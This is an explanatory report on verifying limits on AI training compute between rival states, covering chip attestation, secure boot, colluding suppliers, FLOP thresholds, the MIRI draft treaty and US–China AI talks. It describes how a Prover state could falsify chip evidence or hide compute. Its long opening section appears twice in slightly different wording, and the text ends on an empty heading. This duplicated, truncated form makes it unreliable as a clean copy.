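# Hardware for verifying limits on AI compute between rival states

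## The problem: two rival states and no trusted inspector

Verifying limits on AI compute means checking whether a state keeps to an agreed ceiling on the computing power it uses to build and run artificial intelligence. The idea comes from arms control, where treaty partners count each other's missiles. For AI, the parties would count specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Verification is hardest between two rival states that can each attack chips in their own laboratories, may each make their own chips, and will not accept any neutral party as inspector.

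Any such check has two roles. The *Prover* is the state whose compute is being inspected, together with its companies. The *Verifier* is the rival state that inspects it. Under a mutual agreement, each state has both roles. If the United States and China both accepted a limit, China would be the Verifier for a data centre in Texas and the Prover for one in Inner Mongolia.

### Why compute, and why a promise is not enough

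A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable, gets its abilities from training, in which a program processes an enormous amount of data and gradually adjusts billions of numerical parameters. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or addition, such as 3.1 times 2.7, is a floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for this arithmetic, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that fill AI data centres.

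Developers need so many accelerators because one alone would take far too long. Suppose an accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a single accelerator roughly 2,700 years.

This bulk makes compute a candidate for regulation. Training also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those onto a drive. Accelerators are physical objects, and they outperform other hardware at AI work by so much that an evader cannot simply switch to ordinary processors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a long study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its case for hardware-based checks on these two facts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working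 paper that has not yet had formal peer review, covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, which excludes small users.

A state that fears what frontier AI might do could limit its own development unilaterally, but it might then lose ground and still face the danger, because its rival would go on building the systems that worried it. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Both states may prefer mutual restraint to an unrestrained race, yet each does best if it races while the other holds back, and worst if it holds back alone. A promise alone doesn't change these incentives, but evidence of whether each side is complying can, provided it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater has gained much.

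This reasoning already shapes domestic politics. Baker and colleagues quote an American legislator worried about "ceding ground to China" through aggressive regulation. They also report that Chinese officials backed away from stricter proposals amid discussion that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a hopeful precedent. According to Harack and colleagues, it became possible partly because new ways of verifying missiles had widened the range of realistic deals. Inspectors can count missiles, but a satellite image of a data centre and its power lines doesn't show whether the chips inside are forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model. So the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation and a way to get evidence from the chips themselves.

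### What a chip can show about itself

The basic instrument is the *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity, which another party can check. An accelerator might use a secret key stored inside it to sign a message giving its serial number, software version and last start time. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message was signed with that secret key and that nobody has altered it since. A bank card does much the same when it authorises a payment.

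The signature does not prove that the statement is true, or that the key is still held only by the chip. Verification therefore depends on the *root of trust*, the small part of the chip that holds the secret key. Someone who extracts that key can make an ordinary computer sign as if it were the chip, just as a forger who steals a passport office's official stamp can produce any number of perfect passports.

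*Secure boot* controls what software the chip runs. When the power comes on, fixed circuitry checks that the system software carries an approved signature, and the chip starts only if it does. Games consoles use this feature to block modified software. On an accelerator, it could ensure that the program that records the chip's work is the one both states have examined, not a version altered to omit some of that work.

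Both features are open to physical attack. A device is *tamper-evident* if an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find, as with the seal on an electricity meter. The seal does not prevent an attack, and it is useless unless someone inspects it. A device is *tamper-proof* if an attack either fails or disables the device. Some card-payment terminals, for example, erase their keys when someone opens the case. Whether a device is tamper-proof depends on the attacker. A terminal that withstands a thief with a screwdriver may not withstand a national laboratory with microscopes, ample time and hundreds of spare units to practise on.

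### When everyone on the other side may collude

Baker and colleagues note that some versions of secure boot and attestation are already common in AI chips because of their cybersecurity benefits. For example, a cloud customer wants assurance that the data-centre operator renting it machines cannot read its data. The customer distrusts the operator but trusts the chip's designer. Most commercial security works this way, with one suspect party and others that vouch for the equipment.

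Between rival states nobody on the Prover's side can vouch for anything. Four parties handle an accelerator over its life, and each might act on its government's orders:

- The designer could leave a concealed way of producing false attestations.
- The manufacturer could keep copies of the secret keys, or make chips that appear in no record.
- The data-centre operator controls the building, and so decides who gets time alone with the hardware.
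- The user, an AI company or a ministry, writes the declaration of what the chips were doing.

Any of these would be serious alone. Together they remove the usual safeguards, since each party's records would normally expose another's lie. For example, if a company that answers to the Prover's government issues the signatures that secure boot checks, that company can sign a dishonest version of the software, and the chip will start it.

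Verification is easier when a government checks its own companies, because it can send police and subpoena employees. It is also easier when an exporter checks foreign customers, because the exporter at least knows that its own industry designed the chips. States with their own chip industries would have neither advantage in a mutual agreement. China already lacks the second advantage, since a Chinese Verifier inspecting American data centres would find American-designed accelerators throughout.

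The Prover also distrusts its rival, so a verification system has to satisfy both sides. A monitoring device supplied by the rival could be used to spy on the Prover's most valuable models and perhaps its military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure. They regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

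The hardware should be designed for the worst case, in which none of the four parties is honest. A Verifier cannot tell from outside which of them to trust, and if a scheme relied on one of them, the Prover would know exactly whom to recruit. It is unlikely that every engineer in a country would join a plot, and full collusion is risky because each additional accomplice might talk. For that reason, Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their verification methods, though they concede that the results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

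### Four things the Verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. Suppose the Prover declares that a data centre with ten thousand accelerators spent 100 days of the past year training a single model, using 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

1. *Declared work is described truthfully.* The Verifier needs evidence that this training run happened as stated and produced the model in question, and not some larger one.
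2. *Declared work meets the rules.* Under a simple cap this means comparing a number with a ceiling. Other rules need more, such as a test of whether the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.
3. *Known data centres do nothing undeclared.* The same chips had another 265 days in the year. At the same pace they could have performed a further 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Verifier must know where that capacity went.
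4. *No hidden compute exists.* The Prover might own another ten thousand accelerators in a building that it has never mentioned, or a large number scattered over many small sites.

The subgoals get harder down the list, at least for a pure compute limit. Truthful description and compliance concern things the Prover has declared, so there is a record to examine. The other two subgoals are claims that something does not exist. A chip can sign an account of its own activity, but that signature is no evidence about unknown chips, so the search for hidden data centres falls largely to inspectors and intelligence agencies. Success on one subgoal also cannot make up for failure on another, so perfect monitoring of the ten thousand declared chips achieves little if the forbidden model is training elsewhere.

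Meeting all four would still not show whether the limit itself was strict enough. Baker and colleagues point out that one might establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, and still not know whether that number was low enough to address the danger that prompted the rule.

The working paper proposes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chip. Two use outside equipment, namely taps on the cables between chips and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In the authors' view, each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself once fully built, and together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. This assessment rests on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the authors' own analysis. The paper acknowledges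 that opponents could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has advanced a good deal. The severe security challenges it lists for the on-chip layer include untrusted suppliers, which is the same problem as the colluding state.

### How far off is a working system?

Harack and colleagues find that many international AI agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology, and some are verifiable with existing hardware. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where sensitive checks could run without revealing their contents. They rate detailed regulation of AI in weapons as having only limited verifiability even after the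 five years.

To keep these conclusions robust, the study makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so that small data centres matter as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute yields much more capability than before.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
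- Treaties may have to govern even that secret work in detail.

A plan that works under these four demanding assumptions deserves some credit. But the assumptions concern how AI develops and how secret its uses are. They do not specify how strong the Prover's laboratories are, or suppose that the Prover makes the chips being inspected. For two rivals with advanced chip industries, those conditions are the most likely to disrupt the timetable, so I would read "five years" as an estimate for a well-funded programme whose hardware problems turn out to be solvable.

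## The problem: two rival states and no trusted inspector

Verifying limits on AI compute means checking whether a state keeps to an agreed ceiling on the computing power it uses to build and run artificial intelligence. The idea comes from arms control, where treaty partners count each other's missiles. For AI, they would count specialised chips and the calculations those chips perform. Verification is hardest between two rival states that can each attack chips in their own laboratories, may each make their own chips, and will not accept a neutral inspector.

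Any such check has two roles. The *Verifier* is the state that inspects, and the *Prover* is the rival state, together with its companies, whose compute is inspected. Under a mutual agreement, each state has both roles. If the United States and China both accepted a limit, China would be the Verifier for a data centre in Texas and the Prover for one in Inner Mongolia.

### Why compute, and why a promise is not enough

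Frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, get their abilities from training, in which a program processes an enormous amount of data and gradually adjusts billions of numerical parameters. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A single calculation, such as 3.1 times 2.7, is a floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for this arithmetic. The graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres are the familiar example.

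Developers need so many accelerators because one would take too long to do the work alone. Suppose an accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a single accelerator roughly 2,700 years.

This bulk makes compute a candidate for regulation. Training also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those onto a drive. Accelerators are physical objects, and they outperform other hardware at AI work by so much that an evader cannot simply switch to ordinary processors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its case for hardware-based checks largely on these two facts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),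 a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, so its checks would not apply to small users.

If a state that fears what frontier AI might do limits only its own development, it might lose ground and still face the danger, because its rival would keep building the systems that worry it. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Both states may prefer mutual restraint to an unrestrained race, yet each does best if it races while the other holds back, and worst if it holds back alone. A promise by itself does not change these incentives, but evidence of whether a state is keeping its promise can, if it arrives early enough for the other side to respond before a cheat has gained much.

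The same reasoning already shapes domestic politics. Baker and colleagues quote an American legislator who worried about "ceding ground to China" through aggressive regulation. They also describe the Chinese government backing away from stricter proposals amid discussion that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a hopeful precedent. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made the treaty possible. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas a satellite image of a data centre and its power lines looks much the same whether the chips inside are forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model. The Verifier therefore needs the Prover's cooperation and a way to get evidence from the chips themselves.

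### What a chip can show about itself

The basic instrument is the *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity, which another party can check. For example, an accelerator might use a secret key stored in the device to sign a message giving its serial number, software version and the time it last started. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A bank card does much the same when it authorises a payment.

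The signature cannot prove that the statement is true, or that the key is still only where it should be. Its value therefore depends on the *root of trust*, the small part of the chip that holds the secret key. Someone who extracts that key can make an ordinary computer sign as if it were the chip, much as a forger who steals a passport office's official stamp can make any number of perfect passports.

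*Secure boot* controls which software the chip runs. When the power comes on, fixed circuitry checks that the system software carries an approved signature, and the chip starts only if it does. Games consoles use this feature to block modified software. On an accelerator, it could ensure that the program recording the chip's work is the one both states have examined, rather than a version altered to omit some of that work.

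Both features are open to physical attack, and two terms describe the defences. A device is *tamper-evident* if an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find, as with the seal on an electricity meter. The seal does not prevent tampering, and it is useful only if someone inspects it. A device is *tamper-proof* if an attack fails or disables the device. Some card-payment terminals, for example, erase their keys when the case is opened. Whether a device counts as tamper-proof depends on the attacker. A terminal that withstands a thief with a screwdriver may not withstand a national laboratory with ample time and hundreds of spare units to practise on.

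### When everyone on the other side may collude

Secure boot and attestation are familiar technologies, and Baker and colleagues note that some versions of on-chip security are already common because of their cybersecurity benefits. For example, a cloud customer may want assurance that the company renting out the machines cannot read its data. The customer distrusts that company but trusts the chip's designer. Much commercial security works this way, with one suspect party and others who vouch for the equipment.

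Between rival states nobody on the Prover's side can vouch for anything. Four parties handle an accelerator over its life, and each might act on its government's orders:

- The designer could leave a concealed way of producing false attestations.
- The manufacturer could keep copies of the secret keys, or make chips that appear in no record.
- The data-centre operator controls the building, and so decides who gets time alone with the hardware.
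- The user, an AI company or a ministry, writes the declaration of what the chips were doing.

Any of these problems would be serious alone, and together they remove the usual safeguards, because one party's records would normally expose another's lie. With secure boot, for example, if the approved signatures come from a company that answers to the Prover's government, that company can sign a dishonest version of the software, and the chip will start it as normal.

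Verification is easier when a government checks its own companies, because it can send police and subpoena employees. It is also easier when an exporter checks foreign customers, because the exporter at least knows that its own industry designed the chips. States with their own chip industries would have neither advantage when verifying a mutual agreement. A Chinese Verifier inspecting American data centres would already lack both, since it would have no police powers there and most of the accelerators would be American-designed.

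The Prover also distrusts its rival. A monitoring device supplied by the rival could be used to spy on the Prover's most valuable models and perhaps its military secrets. The openness needed to show compliance may therefore make a state less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

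The hardware should be designed for the worst case, in which all four parties collude. A Verifier cannot tell from outside which of them is honest, and a scheme that relies on one of them gives the Prover an obvious target for recruitment. Full collusion is still risky, because each additional accomplice might talk, and it is unlikely that every engineer in a country would take part. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their verification methods, but concede that the results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

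### Four things the Verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. Suppose the Prover declares that a data centre with ten thousand accelerators spent 100 days of the past year training a single model, using 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

1. *Declared work is described truthfully.* The Verifier needs evidence that this training run happened as stated and produced the model in question, and not some other one.
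2. *Declared work meets the rules.* Under a simple cap this means comparing a number with a ceiling. Other rules need more, such as a test of whether the model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.
3. *Known data centres do nothing undeclared.* The same chips had another 265 days in the year. At the same pace they could have performed a further 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Verifier must know where that capacity went.
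4. *No hidden compute exists.* The Prover might own another ten thousand accelerators in a building that it has never mentioned, or a large number scattered over many small sites.

For a pure compute limit, the last two subgoals are the hard ones: showing that there is no undeclared work and that there are no hidden chips. Truthful description and compliance concern what the Prover has declared, so there is a record to examine. The last two require proving that something doesn't exist, and a signed account from a known chip is no evidence about an unknown one. Finding hidden data centres therefore takes inspectors and intelligence agencies. Success on one subgoal cannot make up for failure on another, since perfect monitoring of the ten thousand declared chips achieves little if the forbidden model is being trained elsewhere.

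Meeting all four would still not show whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it. Baker and colleagues point out that this would need a separate analysis, even with proof beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train.

To meet the subgoals, they propose six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chip. Two use outside equipment, with one tapping the cables between chips and the other using sensors to measure quantities such as power draw. The remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, if fully built, based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They accept that a cheating state could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has advanced a good deal. They list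 untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for the on-chip layer, which is the same problem as the colluding state.

### How far off a working system is

Harack and colleagues are optimistic overall. They think many international AI agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would require purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where sensitive checks could run without revealing their contents. They expect detailed regulation of AI in weapons to have only limited verifiability even after the five years.

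This conclusion rests on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres matter as well as large ones. Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute may yield far more capability. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Treaties may have to govern even that work in detail.

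The plan deserves some credit for holding up under these four assumptions, but they concern how AI develops and how secret its uses are. None of them specifies how strong the Prover's laboratories are or supposes that the Prover makes the chips under inspection. For two rivals with advanced chip industries, those conditions are the most likely to upset the timetable. The agreement between the Oxford and RAND studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Miles Brundage is an author of both. Five years is best read as an estimate for a well-funded programme whose hardware problems turn out to be solvable.

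Political change can happen faster than that. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks as evidence that a severe enough shock can bring deep and relatively quick cooperation, even between geopolitical rivals. Governments that wanted an AI agreement after such a shock would have to use whatever verification technology already existed.

### The US–China talks as of December 2026

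As far as the public record to early December 2026 shows, the United States and China are not negotiating a compute limit or a verification clause. They do have a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel.

The dialogue grew out of trade talks. In September the US and China held a first exchange on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days, after which both governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue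 amid AI tensions* (2026), that it was unclear which incidents would warrant a message.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. It stresses that they are not a form of arms control and have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), thinks even these measures may be close to the most the relationship can support for now.

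Expectations for the November meeting were modest. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, but TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* (2026) reports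 the remark without further detail.

The formal round of the dialogue was scheduled for a separate date, 27 November, according to an advance report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (2026), *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether the delegations met that day is unconfirmed, because news searches in early December found no account of the round or of any result.

Meanwhile, competition over chips has intensified. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that China was in any case ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, though,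 an American Verifier will face data centres full of chips designed by its rival, as a Chinese Verifier already does.

Researchers outside government in both countries have begun to work together on verification. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which Chinese and Western researchers draw on past cooperation to explore what the two states could verify and what the limits are. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

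## Choosing what must be measured and attested

Two treaties that both limit AI compute could need quite different evidence. If a treaty caps the number of accelerators a state may hold, the Verifier has to count chips and can ignore what they do. If it caps the FLOP in a training run, the Verifier has to know what the chips computed, which of them worked together and for how long. The states should settle the wording before anyone designs hardware, because it determines what the hardware must attest.

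### The illustrative case

Suppose two rival states each declare 1,000,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Both promise that no training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A run here means all the computation that adjusts one model's parameters, at any number of sites, including after pauses and in later rounds of training. They set no limit on inference, which means running a finished model.

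An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use that speed as the unit of computing capacity in a draft treaty. At 40% of that peak, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. For 10,000 chips:

- 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s
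- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The limit therefore corresponds to about 290,000 chip-days, in any combination of chips and days. About 800 chips would reach it in a year, and the full million in seven hours. Over a year the million chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, and a forbidden run just over the limit would use only 0.08% of that.

Assuming that both states declare the same number of chips is a simplification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. For a state with ten million chips, the forbidden run would be 0.008% of the year's computation, so the same limit is harder to verify in the state with more hardware.

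### Seven quantities, and how each could be false

Depending on the wording, the Verifier may need up to seven kinds of information about the declared chips:

- *Identity* is which physical chip is answering. Another machine could be answering with a stolen key.
- *Location* is where the chip is. Other equipment might relay its answers from the declared site, or the operator might move it after the check.
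- *Operations done* is the amount of arithmetic. Someone might alter the counter, or the counter might miss some types of arithmetic.
- *Links to other chips* show which chips could work on one model. A cabling plan might omit a connection, or the operator might add one later.
- *Software state* is which programs the chip is running. A check at start-up can miss a change made afterwards.
- *The workload record* connects the arithmetic to a particular job. The operator writes it, and could label training as inference or enter one run as several.
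- *Continuity over time* is whether all this stayed true between checks. A gap in the messages, or old messages sent again, could conceal a change.

The technologies for collecting this evidence vary widely in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative, based on a review of published proposals. Physical inspection is deployable now, and chip registries and software-based location checks are near-term. Counting operations on the chip and producing cryptographic proof of a training run both still need research and development. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, but whether this is true depends on which limit the treaty sets.

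### Five kinds of limit

The table gives the evidence for five kinds of limit. The last column is for the case where the Verifier wants to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP by a state with a million chips.

| Limit | Quantities needed | How finely |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips held | Identity, location, continuity | To within about 800 chips, since that many could complete the run in a year |
| Size of a connected cluster | Identity, location, links, continuity | Down to the individual building, and every link fast enough to carry training traffic |
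| Total FLOP in one training run | All seven | Unexplained work below 0.08% of a year's capacity |
| Training banned, inference allowed | Identity, location, links, software state, workload record, continuity | Every substantial job classified correctly, though its exact FLOP matters less |
| Chips switched off | Identity, location, continuity | Checks more often than every 29 days for 10,000 chips, or every seven hours for all of them |

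A cap on chips takes relatively little evidence to verify, but it also restrains little. A state allowed a million accelerators could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about seven hours. To make that run take a year, the cap would have to be about 800 chips, which no state with an AI industry would accept. A chip cap can slow the growth of a country's total capacity, but it cannot control which models the country trains.

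Cluster limits depend on what "connected" means. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in 2025, set reporting rules for clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking, according to Ansari. In the draft treaty, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together. Because any one of these conditions is enough, the definition covers more clusters, but the last condition requires evidence about the work as well as the cables. A cluster limit also doesn't count the combined computation of separate clusters. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds in a simulation that the draft's cluster threshold would not by itself prevent large training runs split across clusters, although the simulation extrapolates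 far beyond published experiments.

A FLOP limit comes closest to what the states fear, but it needs the most evidence. If 10,000 chips each report 10^21 FLOP, the total is 10^25, but that could be one run at the limit or ten runs well below it. The Verifier can tell which only from the links and the workload record. It can also check the count against the model, because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens should need about 10^25 FLOP.

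The word "run" creates further difficulties. Ansari lists four known loopholes in FLOP thresholds: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more compute when the model answers questions. The illustrative case covers fine-tuning and enlargement by counting all the training that one model receives. It does not count the compute used to train another model whose abilities were transferred to it. Extra compute used to answer questions is inference, so no limit on training compute covers it.

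Banning training removes the need for a precise FLOP count, but the Verifier then has to tell training from inference on chips that can do both. Ansari reports that classifiers using data such as power draw and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even if the 5% error meant only that 5% of chip time could be used for undetected training, that would be enough for about 63 runs at the limit every year.

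*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a physical restriction instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a model produces, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The Verifier would then have to check links more closely but could check software less closely. The restriction weakens if developers find ways to train with less communication. MIRI's *Summary* of that study (2026) recommends chips designed so that they cannot train at all. It warns that the inference chips now on the market do not qualify, since a determined state might manage to train on them.

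Chips that are switched off have no work to describe, but they also cannot sign anything, so evidence about that period has to come from inspectors, outside equipment, or a log read later. In *Part III* of a study of secure processors for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each device record when its power goes on and off.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines several of these limits. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The thresholds are accordingly strict:

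- Training above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited.
- Further training of an existing model is prohibited above 10^23 FLOP. This includes any model that predates the agreement.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must first hand over the code, the data and a FLOP estimate, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
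- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.
- Any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility. States have 120 days to register these chips and must update the register at least every 90 days.

The limits on cluster size and training compute are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so reaching the forbidden level on a small unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

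Inspectors could also limit the declared chips' link speed, rate of computation or numerical precision, which would help separate permitted inference from forbidden training. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips must be powered off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft allows exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, some of them above 10^24 FLOP. Each exemption adds to the evidence needed, because the Verifier must confirm that exempt runs serve their stated purpose.

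The proposal describes these figures as best guesses, and other proposals differ greatly. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Only four set thresholds, and their outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A lower threshold makes verification much harder. For a state with a million H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.008% of a year's capacity, while a run of 10^27 is 8%. To rule out the larger run, a Verifier must account for 92% of chip time, which might plausibly be done with fairly crude methods. Ruling out the smaller run requires accounting for 99.992%, which would probably need far more precise methods.

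### Why the 29 days will shrink

The arithmetic for the illustrative case depends on the type of chip, the number format and the algorithms. The table changes one of these at a time and always assumes 10,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| Change | Useful FLOP/s per chip | FLOP in the run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10^14 | 10^25 | 29 days |
| 8-bit numbers | 8 × 10^14 | 10^25 | 14 days |
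| Newer chips (Nvidia GB200) | 9 × 10^14 | 10^25 | 13 days |
| Ten sites with 1,000 chips each | 4 × 10^14 | 10^25, or 10^24 per site | 29 days |
| One year of better algorithms | 4 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| Three years of better algorithms | 4 × 10^14 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 26 hours |

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, which makes it faster but less exact. Rahman's hardware tables show the H100 doing twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, developers could do twice as many 8-bit operations under the same limit. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting whichever is higher, the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations. Newer chips are also faster, so a declaration of "10,000 accelerators" doesn't establish their total computing power unless it also gives the model. The register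 must therefore record each chip's speed.

Suppose a developer splits a training run that reaches the compute limit evenly across ten sites. The total compute stays the same, at least if the slower connections waste no work, but each site would show only a tenth of the limit, and an inspector who looked at the sites separately would see nothing wrong. The workload records must therefore identify the model as well as the site. It is uncertain how far developers could spread out a run in this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether methods that need little communication can keep up with training in the largest data centres.

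Algorithmic improvements have the largest effect over time. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving on its own. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, which about 30 H100s could perform in a year. A limit fixed at 10^25 FLOP would therefore permit increasingly capable models. Keeping capability constant would require lowering the limit each year, and after three years the evidence would have to be precise enough to verify a limit 27 times smaller.

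The MIRI draft responds by restricting research into more efficient training. This rule is much more intrusive than a compute cap, and chips cannot verify it. Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because they argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Governments would then need to govern only the frontier as it moves. Their argument works for an agreement that supervises the largest developers, but it is less convincing for a strict cap, which holds back compliant developers while a cheat benefits from the same algorithms.

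The 10^25 limit will probably change, so it should not be permanently built into the hardware. If a chip attests only that a run was "below the limit", it becomes useless when the limit moves. Attesting the run's total compute avoids this problem but reveals more about the Prover's work to the rival.

### Which chips are in scope

The draft defines an AI chip as a specialised circuit designed mainly for AI, and allows for other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose. It leaves the exact definition to an annex. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates AI chips from others, so they rely on the combined computing speed of a cluster, measured in H100s.

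US export controls already use a technical definition of this kind. Aarne and Petrie argue that the October 2023 revision covered the relevant chips. Their evidence is that buyers who had found legal ways around the earlier rules turned to smuggling. This is reasonable evidence that a definition can work, though the smuggling also shows that it needs enforcement.

Consumer graphics cards are a difficult case because the best gaming cards, as Aarne and Petrie note, are not dramatically weaker than data-centre GPUs. Aarne and Petrie would still exempt them, since a state or large company could hardly collect enough for a major run without attracting attention. MIRI also considers most ordinary processors and consumer GPUs too weak to need monitoring for now, and expects the scope to change as algorithms improve. The exemption is sensible while a forbidden run needs 290,000 chip-days, but it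 would be much harder to defend if that requirement fell threefold each year, reaching 11,000 after three years.

The illustrative case covers every data-centre accelerator, with capacity measured in H100 equivalents, and exempts consumer cards. Registration can cover more chips than monitoring does. Aarne and Petrie would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, because registering a chip costs little and makes it easier to add oversight later.

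### How much error to permit

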